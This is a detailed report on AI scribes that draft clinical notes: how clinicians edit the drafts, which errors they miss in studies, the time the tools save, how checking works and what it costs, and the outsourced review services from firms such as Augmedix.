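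Most edits concern clinical facts, but not all of these edits correct errors. Some clearly do. In one example, the draft gave the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Other edits make a true statement more precise, such as replacing "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy", which means that the seizures start in one part of the brain and have not responded to drugs.

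The researchers compared the drafts with the final notes rather than with the conversations, so they could not always tell a correction from an addition. They selected 200 notes, all of which had been edited. Their results show what clinicians do when they edit, but not how often they edit or what they miss.

### Why clinicians make these changes

For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine, 27 of whom had used the Abridge scribe in more than 50 visits. Seventeen mentioned editing to protect the accuracy of the record. Twenty-five mentioned making the note precise enough for their specialty, 25 mentioned meeting billing or legal requirements, and 26 wanted notes that were more professional or quicker to read. The counts reflect what came up in conversation, so they do not rank the reasons by importance,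 but they suggest that a clinician can do a lot of editing for reasons that have little to do with errors.

The clinicians often described errors that an outsider would struggle to catch. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. During another visit, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy orders, and the software put that discussion into the note. The software also tended to drop questions the patient had answered "no" to, and clinicians put them back. These negative answers matter because they show which diagnoses the clinician considered and ruled out.

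Billing requirements also make the note differ from the conversation. An oncology clinician said that billing rules require far more detail about the patient's consent than anyone would naturally say to a patient. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note gives the number of weeks of physiotherapy the patient has tried, because insurers want to see it before they approve an operation. Such additions may be true, since the clinician knows them from the patient's record or previous visits. But an auditor who compared the signed note with the transcript would find no support for them, and would have to check the rest of the record before calling them errors.

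Many of the remaining edits were about wording. Several clinicians complained that the drafts were too long and read like a transcript. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* that drafts often use lay phrasing. For example, a doctor asks about black stool but wants the note to use the medical term and say that the patient "denies melena". That edit makes the note easier for colleagues to read, though probably harder for the patient.

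### When the draft sounds too sure

Some edits fall between style and fact because they change how certain a diagnosis sounds. Clinicians in the Irvine interviews said they would describe a diagnosis as possible and the draft would present it as definite. One said the software treated a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. The next doctor might then stop looking for another cause. Clinicians also had a defensive reason to add doubt, since a phrase like "low suspicion for lupus" protects them if the patient turns out to have lupus.

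Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied changes to hedging in 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections. They compiled a list of 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe", and counted them in the passages that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections, the reworded text had a hedge where the original had none, and in 3,135 the clinician had removed every hedge. Of the 6,568 sections where they could score the direction of the change, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 more certain. In the rest, the changes cancelled out.

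The researchers conclude that clinicians tend to make the drafts more tentative, but the effect is smaller than the raw counts suggest. Reworded passages contained 49% more hedges than the originals, but they were also 43% longer on average, so hedges per hundred words barely rose, from about 2.9 to 3.0. The list of hedges also includes "or" and "if", and swapping one for the other may have nothing to do with a diagnosis. The direct substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), and the reverse change was not among the ten most common.

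Dermatologists and rheumatologists shifted the text furthest towards uncertainty, whereas endocrinologists and urologists on average made it more certain. A vendor that made every draft more cautious would save some clinicians work and create more for others.

### Experiments with known errors

To measure how many errors clinicians miss, researchers need to know where the errors are before the clinician starts reading. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 draft replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

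- a mistake in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. Fifteen failed to flag the ketoacidosis, and only one caught and corrected all four. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

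Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. This is the experiment's most worrying result for anyone inclined to assume that an edited note has been checked.

Clinicians might catch more errors in visit notes. The doctors in the experiment had never met the patients, so they had no visit to remember. Spotting most of the errors also took medical judgement about the advice, whereas checking a visit note mainly requires recalling what happened. Someone who has just examined a sprained ankle and recommended rest has a good chance of noticing an instruction to start aspirin. The results also don't show how many doctors would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

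However, errors were unusually common in the experiment. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) had a significant error, while 5.3% of drafts at Davis had a serious one. Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, clinicians whose drafts contain errors less often would be even less vigilant.

In *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training medical students and junior doctors, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out that relying on clinician review requires clinicians to be competent at reviewing drafts and to actually review them. They argue that the published evidence establishes neither. They say no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in AI drafts or whether the notes trainees sign are accurate.

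They propose exercises that would fill part of this gap. A trainee would conduct a simulated visit with an AI scribe running, then correct a draft in which instructors had planted errors. The trainee would also estimate how thoroughly they had checked the draft and compare that with the number of errors they found. A clinic could use the same exercise to test its experienced staff. Nobody has yet shown that such training improves error detection, and few trainees receive any. Raka and colleagues found public evidence of interest in AI education at 13 of the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding, but no curriculum at any of the 25 that explicitly covered AI scribes.

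### Why good drafts get less attention

Automation bias makes an accurate product harder to supervise. Clinicians would read every draft with suspicion if half contained an obvious error, but when serious errors appear in one draft out of 20, a clinician can go a whole morning without seeing one. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, told Medical Economics that after 49 perfect notes he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth. He isn't worried about losing the ability to judge a note's accuracy, but that ability is of little use to a clinician who has stopped paying attention. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a government agency, warned of automation bias in its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which Bala quotes.

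Reviewing a note may also demand less thought than writing one. According to Raka and colleagues, writing a note forces the clinician to select facts and rank them by importance, while a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly. Wachter has noticed that typing a note used to remind him, halfway through a sentence, of a question he had forgotten to ask. A finished draft provides no such reminder, and the patient may have left by the time the clinician reads it.

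Clinicians know that they are supposed to check. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who tried an AI scribe in a simulated ward round expected to review and approve everything it produced. The clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submission, but the study could test that condition only through the clinicians' own audits of random notes. Asking clinicians whether they review their drafts reveals what they believe they should do, and probably overstates how much they review at the end of a long day.

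### Checking a visit from memory

Some clinicians read the draft before the patient has left, and others wait until the evening. At Davis, physicians started the study's quality form a median of 3.9 hours after the recording ended, and they started a quarter of the forms more than 21 hours after the visit. They may have signed the notes earlier or later.

Taylor and colleagues say that same-day review should limit the problem of fading memory. It helps, but a clinician who sees 20 patients in eight hours could see about ten more during a 3.9-hour delay. The delay most harms the search for omissions. The Davis form had a question on whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included, but a physician who has forgotten a detail cannot notice that it is missing.

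Relying on an AI scribe may also weaken the clinician's memory of the consultation. People remember information better when they have produced it than when they have only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. One hospital doctor told Cresswell and colleagues that dictating a letter is how you remember the case and work out what to say about it. A few users in the same study found that the AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not remind them of the earlier consultation. A GP said that reading an AI summary of the last visit took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes.

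According to Medical Economics, researchers at the University of Edinburgh came across anecdotal reports of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. Nobody has established how common this is.

A draft could change what the clinician remembers, and memory would then no longer be an independent check on the draft. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants worried about anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first version one sees. One draft in that study wrongly described a patient's mood as "euphoric". A psychiatrist who read that straight after the visit would probably reject it, but by evening the same psychiatrist might wonder whether the patient had been rather cheerful.

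### Clinicians who correct heavily

Plenty of clinicians edit the software's drafts. Many of those Cresswell and colleagues interviewed spent considerable time between consultations removing irrelevant detail, reorganising the text and adding what the software had missed, including drug doses and important parts of the patient's history. Medical secretaries also did some of this work. This editing offset the time the software was supposed to save, and some primary care staff stopped using the software before the pilot ended.

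The Irvine figures also show extensive rewriting. Across the 62,811 pairs of sections that Zhou and colleagues analysed, clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences from the drafts and added 165,939. That averages more than three deletions and more than two additions per section, although the method counts a heavily reworded sentence as both a deletion and an addition.

This is good evidence that clinicians don't routinely sign drafts unread. It is weaker evidence that they catch serious errors, because a clinician can spend several minutes shortening paragraphs and still overlook a wrong dose. The clinicians who edit most may also be the most likely to stop using the software. Some UCSF physicians tried an AI scribe, caught errors and decided they could not trust it. If the most alert clinicians stop using it, the remaining users will be more trusting on average, and a clinic could mistake the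 resulting fall in its edit rate for an improvement in the drafts.

Guo and colleagues found that some clinicians used the scribe only for the sections of the note they considered reliable, which leaves them less AI text to check. At Irvine, clinicians can insert the history, examination, results and plan separately. A psychiatry clinician who called the drafted assessments and plans "severely lacking" could keep the history and write the rest.

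## The time it takes to check a note against the visit

A clinician can check a draft note against the visit from memory, by opening the source of selected sentences, by reading the whole transcript, or by replaying the recording. The slower methods catch more errors, but AI scribes save so little time that few clinicians would have time to use these methods for every patient.

### What each kind of check can catch

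Clinicians who check from memory need only time to read and correct the draft, and they can judge findings that nobody said aloud. But few people remember details such as whether a patient said 7.0 or 7.7. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user at the University of Pennsylvania who had to review the drafted history almost immediately, while the visit was still fresh.

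Source-linked review can settle a dose or a date, but only where the checker chooses to open the source.

Someone who reads the whole transcript can also find omissions and remarks that the speaker later took back, but will still miss most speech recognition errors. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, that the software often mishears or drops short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". A patient's "no" can vanish or become a "yes", and the transcript may still read naturally.

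Replaying the recording exposes many of those errors, although even professional transcribers get about 6% of words wrong. A clinic that can replay only a few recordings should start with the visits where speech recognition is least accurate. O'Kane and colleagues report that accuracy falls with background noise and with several speakers, and that error rates are higher for non-native English speakers and higher for Black patients than for white patients.

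Review helps when someone has time for it. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, warn against assuming that results from older speech-recognition systems hold for AI scribes, which also interpret the conversation and can leave things out.

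### How much time AI scribes save

The saving of 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) comes from *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026). They compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not. They measured the change in documentation time in each group and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the scribe. This cancels out anything that slowed both groups equally, such as a new billing rule. Clinicians with a scribe still averaged about 2.6 hours of documentation per eight scheduled hours.

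The 16-minute saving already accounts for any time clinicians spent reviewing drafts in the record system, which the study did not measure separately. The saving would be large for a clinician who signed every draft unread and might disappear for one who compared every draft with its transcript. One of the five centres was UC Davis, where physicians in the earlier pilot left about one note in seven unedited.

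Clinicians may not have the saved minutes free for checking either. Total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other tasks, such as answering messages, handling test results or reviewing documentation for accuracy. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

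Some groups saved more. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes, and those who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3. Only about a third of adopters used it that often. Surgical specialists saved 7.0 minutes. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, so the adopters may have been those who expected to benefit most.

Two trials published together in *NEJM AI* in November 2025 avoid that problem by assigning participants at random. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group. The 1.7% fall with DAX could easily be chance.

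The reported time savings are small. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that Nabla users cut their documentation time by 41 seconds and the control group by 18, so the scribe saved 23 seconds. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* gives the equivalent figure for DAX as 5 seconds. However, physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. If the 23 seconds are an average over all notes and the whole saving came from the recorded visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per recorded visit.

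The other trial took place at the University of Wisconsin, where 66 practitioners began using the Abridge scribe in three groups at staggered dates, with those still waiting serving as the comparison group. The scribe saved 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.55 hours). Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that the saving barely changed, to 0.34 hours, when they removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations. The apparent reduction in after-hours work was less robust and lost statistical significance when they removed the top 3%.

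Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, who co-wrote an editorial on the two trials, put the time saved at 7 to 22 minutes a day in a post that OncoDaily republished. He warned that some of these figures may be overestimates because the trials relied on Epic Signal, a tool that tracks activity in the Epic record system. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that Signal leaves out the time clinicians spend reading drafts in a vendor's separate app. Rotenstein and colleagues also used Signal.

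Smaller studies often report greater time savings. In the Pennsylvania pilot, time in notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment, and *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found a saving of 1.8 minutes compared with a control group. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 73 seconds per patient in an emergency department.

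Such figures can shrink considerably when a study includes a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which users' time per note fell by 30 seconds, from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes. Non-users' time also fell by 18 seconds, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, which leaves a saving of about 12 seconds attributable to the scribe.

Buyers should also ask whether a claimed time saving was measured or modelled. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, from an Australian public hospital, reports a 35% to 41% reduction in time. It calculates this from the texts of transcripts, drafts and final notes, using assumed reading and typing speeds. Such a model may leave out the time a doctor spends considering whether a sentence is true.

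### A day of 20 visits

Suppose a clinician sees 20 patients in eight scheduled hours and records 15 minutes of conversation with each. At an assumed average of 150 words a minute, including pauses, each transcript has 2,250 words. The AI drafts a 400-word note for each visit. The clinician reads 240 words a minute, close to the average of 238 for English non-fiction that the psychologist Marc Brysbaert calculated in a 2019 review of reading studies.

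| Task | Minutes per visit | Minutes for 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 1.7 | 33 |
| Edit the draft (average in a simulation) | 4.5 | 90 |
| Read the transcript | 9.4 | 188 |
| Replay the recording at normal speed | 15 | 300 |

The reading times don't include comparing the note with the transcript or correcting errors. Even without those steps, reading 20 transcripts would take longer than the 2.6 hours that the adopters in Rotenstein's study spent on all their documentation per eight scheduled hours. Replaying the recordings would take five hours.

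Clinicians already read at least some of their drafts, and the measured savings allow for that, so not all of the 33 minutes for reading drafts would be extra work. The 16 minutes saved have to cover only additional checking. A clinician who now reads half of each draft would use up the entire saving by reading the other half. One who already reads every draft in full could use the 16 minutes to read about 190 words of each transcript, which is less than a tenth of it.

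The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed speeds. Someone who read twice as fast would still need 94 minutes for the transcripts, and replaying the recordings at double speed would take 150 minutes.

Notes may be longer than assumed. In the Pennsylvania pilot, clinicians saw an average of 36.5 patients a week and produced about 244,000 characters of notes, excluding spaces, or roughly 6,700 characters per visit. That is more than 1,000 words. The total includes copied text and perhaps notes that did not come from visits, so the AI draft would account for only part of it. But the clinician signs the whole note, and reading 1,000 words takes more than four minutes. Notes also grew by about a fifth after clinicians started using the scribe.

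O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which editing took 4.5 minutes per visit, and they say that such measurements are uncommon. At that rate, editing notes for 20 visits would take 90 minutes, which still saves time if writing them from scratch would have taken longer. One participant told Duggan and colleagues that the scribe saved 15 minutes a day, but another said that checking and correcting the text took at least as long as writing notes without it.

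Clinicians may value these products even if they save little time. In both randomised trials, some measures of exhaustion or burnout improved among scribe users. A less exhausted doctor might also check notes more carefully, but neither trial was designed to test that.

The revenue from the extra visits would not pay for much help with checking. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that adopting a scribe brought in another $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates, before subtracting the cost of the scribe.

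### The order of a short check

A clinician with a minute or so per note has to decide what to check first. One workable order is:

1. Medicines and doses, including any drug the patient has stopped.
2. Allergies, including whether the note turns an unclear answer into a definite one.
3. Negations, such as "no chest pain", and whether the note has left and right the correct way round.
4. The examination, deleting any finding the clinician did not make.
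5. Diagnoses, including whose they are and how certain the clinician was.
6. The plan, separating what the clinician did from what they proposed, and checking the advice on when to return.
7. What is missing?

Haimovich and Fazel include most of these items in their advice that clinicians verify medications, doses, allergies, negation, laterality (left or right), the assessment and the plan before signing. They do not report testing whether following this advice helps clinicians catch more errors.

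The evidence for individual items is better. In Fox's test of three products, errors about medicines and allergies were the most common, which supports putting them first. The physical examination is not on Haimovich and Fazel's list, but two of Fox's three products described one in notes of telephone calls. For negations, O'Kane and colleagues note that a low average error rate in speech recognition can hide clinically significant mistakes. The clinicians at Irvine said that drafts made tentative diagnoses sound definite. Checking left and right is common sense, since they are easy to confuse and a mistake could lead to surgery on the wrong knee.

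This order is a judgement call. It starts with details where one wrong word can cause harm, so a clinician who gets interrupted will at least have checked those. Its weakness is that it leaves omissions until last. Omissions made up most of the errors in the audits by human reviewers, and by the time the clinician looks for them, a fluent draft may have replaced their own memory of the visit.

A clinician could reduce that risk by recalling the main points of the visit before opening the draft, then looking for each one in the note. For a patient with back pain, those might be a diagnosis of muscle strain, painkillers, and advice to return promptly if a leg goes numb. This takes perhaps ten seconds and fits what psychologists know about anchoring, but it needs testing with real drafts.

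Checking only the listed items doesn't save much reading if the note is already short. If those items take up half of a 400-word draft, reading them takes 50 seconds, which is almost exactly the average time saved per patient. The clinician would also have skipped most of the history, where the draft can record a relative's illness as the patient's own.

### How source links work and what they miss

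To offer source links, the software has to record which part of the transcript supports each part of the note. If it also timestamps each passage of the transcript, it can play the matching audio. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a study in which clinicians could highlight a segment of the note to see the transcript or hear the recording.

DAX Copilot also has a more basic way to check a note. Microsoft's help page, *Review in DAX Copilot for Epic*, explains how to open the note and transcript side by side and search them for a word. Clinicians can also ask the software to summarise the evidence for a diagnosis, but AI writes that summary too, so a careful reader would still check the transcript.

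The help page mentions two features that could undermine a careful check. If the clinician makes another recording to add something, the software generates a new version of the note without their manual edits. A doctor who corrects a dose and then records an afterthought has to correct the dose again. The note view also shows only the sections that the AI drafted, not the text and data that the clinician's shortcuts add in Epic, so the clinician has to check those separately.

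A link can also falsely reassure a checker who stops reading too soon. In Fox's thumb-splint visit, a link from "splint applied" might lead to the sentence in which the clinician proposed the splint, but not to the change of mind that followed. Checkers should read a few lines past the linked passage, especially when it concerns treatment.

The search box is more useful than the links for finding omissions. A checker can search the transcript for "allerg", "milligrams" or "come back" and see whether each result appears in the note. This takes seconds and will catch some missing doses and safety advice. It won't find words that the speech recognition got wrong or symptoms that the patient described in unexpected terms.

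Checkers also have to decide which links to open. Microsoft's *Model and coach review of AI-generated output*, training material for nurses who coach colleagues, says to check the source when something doesn't look right and to "focus on key details, not a full review". That would catch Fox's body temperature of 13.7°C, but probably not the wrong HbA1c result, which looked normal. A better rule is to open the source for every dose, allergy and test result that the clinician cannot confirm from memory, even if it looks plausible.

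If each link takes ten seconds to open and read, checking five links per note would take almost 17 minutes over 20 visits, slightly more than the average saving. The nursing course describes review as a quick step rather than extra work and says that editing time should fall with experience. It could fall because nurses learn to speak more clearly for the software or because they check the notes less closely, and a clinic that measures only editing time could not tell which.

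### Keeping or deleting the recording

Once the audio is deleted, no one can check for misheard words. If the transcript is deleted too, an auditor may be able to tell whether a note is plausible, but not whether it matches the conversation.

O'Kane and colleagues report that retention of audio and transcripts varies by product, and they prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. Haimovich and Fazel say that each service should set its own retention requirements. Some evidence may become harder to reach before anyone deletes it. In Microsoft's nursing product, staff can open the words a value was based on until they file it, and afterwards they have to use the transcript.

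Keeping recordings is most useful when someone discovers an error late. Suppose a pharmacist queries a dose three weeks after the visit. The clinic can correct the dose without the recording, but may need it to find out whether the doctor misspoke, the speech recognition software transcribed the dose wrongly or the language model introduced the error. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the same fault may have affected other patients. A recording can also protect a clinician whose note was right when a patient remembers the visit differently.

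Privacy is the main argument for deleting recordings. A recording contains everything people said, including remarks about relatives and confidences that the clinician deliberately left out of the note, and a leak would expose all of it. Recordings can also become evidence in a lawsuit, so a hospital may want them deleted while an injured patient may want them kept.

Storage may also affect what patients are willing to say. In research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 81.6% of patients consented to an AI scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a longer one that covered data storage and company involvement. Some said they would censor themselves while the software was running. The longer explanation covered several things, so we can't tell from the drop how many people objected to storage. But if a patient doesn't mention a symptom because of the recording, a reviewer who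 checks the recording later won't find it.

Deleting the audio or transcript before the clinician has signed the note is hard to defend, because the clinician needs them to check it. How long to keep them afterwards is less clear. The Amsterdam cardiology clinic's limit of one week after the software produces the note is long enough for a doctor who signs the next day, but too short for a patient who notices a mistake at an appointment a month later. A reasonable compromise would be to keep both for a few months under tight access controls and then delete them, unless someone has questioned the note.

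## Paying someone else to check: outsourced and offshore reviewers

A clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need about three hours to read the visit transcripts. A full-time reviewer has that time, and hiring one in South Asia costs little. Several companies therefore sell a service in which reviewers outside the clinic correct the draft note before the clinician sees it. Whether this makes the signed note safer depends on what the reviewer can check the draft against and whether the clinician still reads it afterwards.

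### How the service works

The best-documented provider is Augmedix, a San Francisco company that began selling remote note-taking in 2014. Its shares used to trade on the Nasdaq, so it had to describe its operations to investors. Its 2023 annual report, *Form 10-K*, explains how its Augmedix Go Assist product works.

The clinician records the visit with a phone app. Software turns the audio into a transcript with labelled speakers, and language models draft the note. One of Augmedix's "medical documentation specialists" then checks the draft against the annotated transcript, corrects it and puts it in the patient's record, where the clinician reads and signs it. The corrected note typically arrives within four hours. The company stores audio for a while for production and quality checks, but the report doesn't cover how often specialists listen to it. Specialists who work only from the transcript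 will miss transcription errors such as "do" in place of "don't".

In 2023 the specialists still copied most notes into the record by hand, so they needed logins to the customers' record systems. Reviewers are more useful when they can see the chart, because it shows which drugs the patient already takes. But when copying by hand, a specialist who has never met the patient could open the wrong record.

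With a second product, Augmedix Live, the specialist follows the visit by audio or video as it happens, writes the note with the software's help and can message the clinician with questions. The specialist's role is closer to a human scribe's than a reviewer's, but most of the company's figures combine the two products. A third product, Augmedix Go, sends the AI's draft straight to the clinician. It went on general sale in December 2023. The company planned to let customers choose what share of their notes a specialist would check, from none to all, and to charge more for more checking.

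### Augmedix in 2023

Augmedix delivered about 70,000 notes a week in the last quarter of 2023. It isn't clear how many of them a specialist had edited, because the report gives the number of human-supported visits as 70,000 a week in one passage and 30,000 in another. The higher figure seems more plausible. The AI-only product had been on general sale for a few weeks at most, and with an average of 1,585 clinicians that year, 70,000 notes a week is about 44 per clinician, an ordinary workload. The 30,000 may be left over from an earlier report.

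Most of the specialists worked in South Asia, and about half of the clinicians had one who did not work for Augmedix.

| Where the specialists worked | Their employer | Share of clinicians served, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Subcontractors | 44% |
| Bangladesh | Augmedix | 41% |
| Sri Lanka | Subcontractor | 7% |
| India | Augmedix | 4% |
| United States | Augmedix | 4% |

Augmedix had 1,056 employees in Bangladesh, 154 in India and 220 in the United States, including engineers and support staff but not subcontractors' employees. The company expected Americans to remain no more than 5% of its specialists.

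In the report, Augmedix warns investors that it has limited control over the specialists its subcontractors employ and limited ability to check that they follow its policies. Companies list many possible risks in these documents, so the warning is not evidence that anything went wrong. But it does mean that the firm a hospital hires may know little about the person correcting the hospital's notes.

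Another of the listed risks had already happened once. In 2020 Epic, whose record system 46% of Augmedix's clinicians used, stopped vendors outside the United States from opening some customers' records unless they already had access. Epic later reconsidered, but a clinic that relies on offshore review could lose it if its software supplier blocks access.

Augmedix had revenue of $44.9 million in 2023, or $28,100 per clinician. It spent $23.3 million providing the service, much of it on specialists, and lost $19.2 million overall. The company told investors that specialists would need to do less work on each note as the software improved, so one specialist could serve more clinicians. That is reasonable if the drafts do get better. But a vendor that charges a fixed subscription also earns more by shortening the check on drafts that are no better, and a customer who doesn't know how long reviewers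 spend on a note can't tell whether the drafts have improved or the checks have just become shorter.

### After the sale to Commure

Augmedix's *Form 8-K* (2024) shows that the business was still growing in the second quarter of 2024, with an average of 1,887 clinicians using its human-supported products and annual revenue of $28,700 per clinician. The company lost $8.5 million that quarter. Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises Augmedix in Definitive Agreement to be Acquired by Commure* reports that Commure, an American health technology company, agreed in July 2024 to buy Augmedix for about $139 million. The sale closed on October 2, 2024, according to an Augmedix press release (2024).

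The Bangladesh operation continued after the sale. Two of its managers in Dhaka told IBT, in the interview *Scripting the Future*, that more than 1,300 people work there. About 300 of them appear to work in a new department that handles billing and insurance claims for American health systems. If so, the growth since 2023 has come from billing, and the rest of the operation is about the same size as it was then.

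The managers say that the specialists now correct and validate AI-generated notes, and that each correction goes back into training the model. That should improve later drafts if the corrections are right. If reviewers regularly miss a certain kind of error, the model may learn to repeat it.

Some of the checking in Dhaka happens after clinicians have signed the notes, which is too late to protect the patient. Commure's *AI Quality Assurance Specialist, Augmedix, Bangladesh* (2025), a job advertisement, asks for someone to compare AI notes with the signed versions, find what was missing or wrong, and revise the templates used for future notes. Because the reviewer takes the signed note as correct, the comparison can't reveal an error the clinician overlooked, such as a wrong dose that appears in both versions.

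Commure also kept the real-time product, at least in name. The app store listing for Augmedix's *Commure Ambient* still advertises a "Live" version with chart preparation and referrals, but doesn't say how much of that work people do.

### What vendors sell in 2026

Some companies now sell the human check separately from the AI scribe. ScribeEMR's *AI Clinical Notes* (2026) describes Amplif.AI, a service for practices that already use a product such as Abridge, DAX or Heidi. A trained scribe reviews and corrects the draft, adds context from earlier notes, and prepares the chart for the physician to sign. ScribeEMR, which announced that it would become Nivaran in September 2026, says the service can cut documentation time by up to 60%, but acknowledges that this is its own figure and doesn't come from a controlled study. Scribe-X bundles a similar check with its own AI, and promises in *AI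 Medical Scribing with Expert Human Review* that a professional scribe reviews every note before it reaches the record.

Neither vendor states in its description whether the reviewer receives the recording or the transcript. This is the most important thing to find out, because a reviewer who has only the draft and the chart can catch a body temperature of 13.7°C but can't tell that the clinician said two tablets when the draft lists one. An outside firm may also have trouble getting the recording or transcript, because they come from a different vendor's product, which may delete the audio early or never store it.

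The descriptions don't name the country where the reviewers work either. ScribeEMR says it complies with American health privacy law and has passed a security audit, and a customer quoted by Scribe-X praises its "remote service model", but the reviewers could still be in the United States or abroad. A buyer has to ask for the country and the names of any subcontractors, and put both in the contract. Augmedix's filing shows why it matters who the subcontractors are.

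### Training and pay

Augmedix recruits many of its specialists straight from university, often with degrees in biology, and also hires experienced medical transcriptionists in India. Recruits abroad train for about three months. They learn how visits and notes work, watch videos of visits, practice on the company's software and have to pass tests. The company offers further training in more than 20 medical specialties. In its 2025 advertisement for the quality assurance job, Commure preferred a degree in biotechnology, medicine or pharmacy but asked for only a basic understanding of clinical language.

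Three months of training can teach someone to notice that a dose in the draft differs from the dose in the transcript, but is much less likely to teach them that a dose is wrong for a patient with kidney disease, or which of ten negative answers a neurologist needs in the note. Some firms employ people with more medical knowledge. KFF Health News' *To Free Doctors From Computers, Far-Flung Scribes Are Now Taking Notes*, from October 2020, mentions that IKS Health used Indian doctors as remote scribes for American ones. According to the article, neither training nor certification was compulsory in the industry.

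It also reports wages, which few sources do, though the figures are six years old. Physicians Angels, a company with 500 remote scribes in India, paid beginners $500 to $600 a month and senior scribes $1,000 to $1,500, plus benefits. Scribes in the United States earned about $2,500 a month. American clinics paid $12 to $25 an hour for the service.

At $2,500 a month, an American scribe would have cost $30,000 a year in wages alone, more than the $28,100 that Augmedix collected per clinician in 2023. At that price, Augmedix could not have given each clinician their own scribe without offshore labour. Augmedix has since warned that wages for skilled staff in India, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka are rising faster than in the United States, so the 2020 figures probably understate today's pay.

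Staff also work night shifts, because the working day in California falls in the late evening and night in Dhaka. The managers there told IBT that the operation runs around the clock and that young employees accept the hours more readily than expected. They gave no figures on whether accuracy falls towards morning.

### What it costs to check one note

ScribeEMR's *AI Scribe with Human Review* (2026) lists a price of $900 per clinician per month. In the company's example, a physician who sees 20 patients a day for 20 days a month pays $2.25 for each of 400 notes. Augmedix's 2023 revenue comes to roughly $12 per note if it produced 70,000 notes a week all year, and somewhat more if it produced fewer in the earlier months. Most of that revenue paid for people to write notes during or after visits, so $12 is not the price of review alone.

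The table compares ScribeEMR's price with the cost of checks of known length. It uses the 15-minute visit, word counts and reading speed from the earlier example of a 20-patient day. The reviewer costs the clinic $14 an hour, the rate Dallas internist Susan Fesmire told KFF Health News she paid for her remote scribe in 2020. The doctor costs $200 an hour, based on ScribeEMR's estimate.

| Check | Minutes per note | Cost per note |
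|---|---|---|
| ScribeEMR's service | Not stated | $2.25 |
| Reviewer reads the draft and transcript | 11 | $2.58 |
| Reviewer reads the draft and replays the recording | 17 | $3.89 |
| Doctor reads the draft and transcript | 11 | $37 |

An offshore reviewer could read every transcript for a fourteenth of what a doctor would cost. Having the reviewer replay every recording, which would take a doctor five hours a day, would still cost less than $80 for 20 visits.

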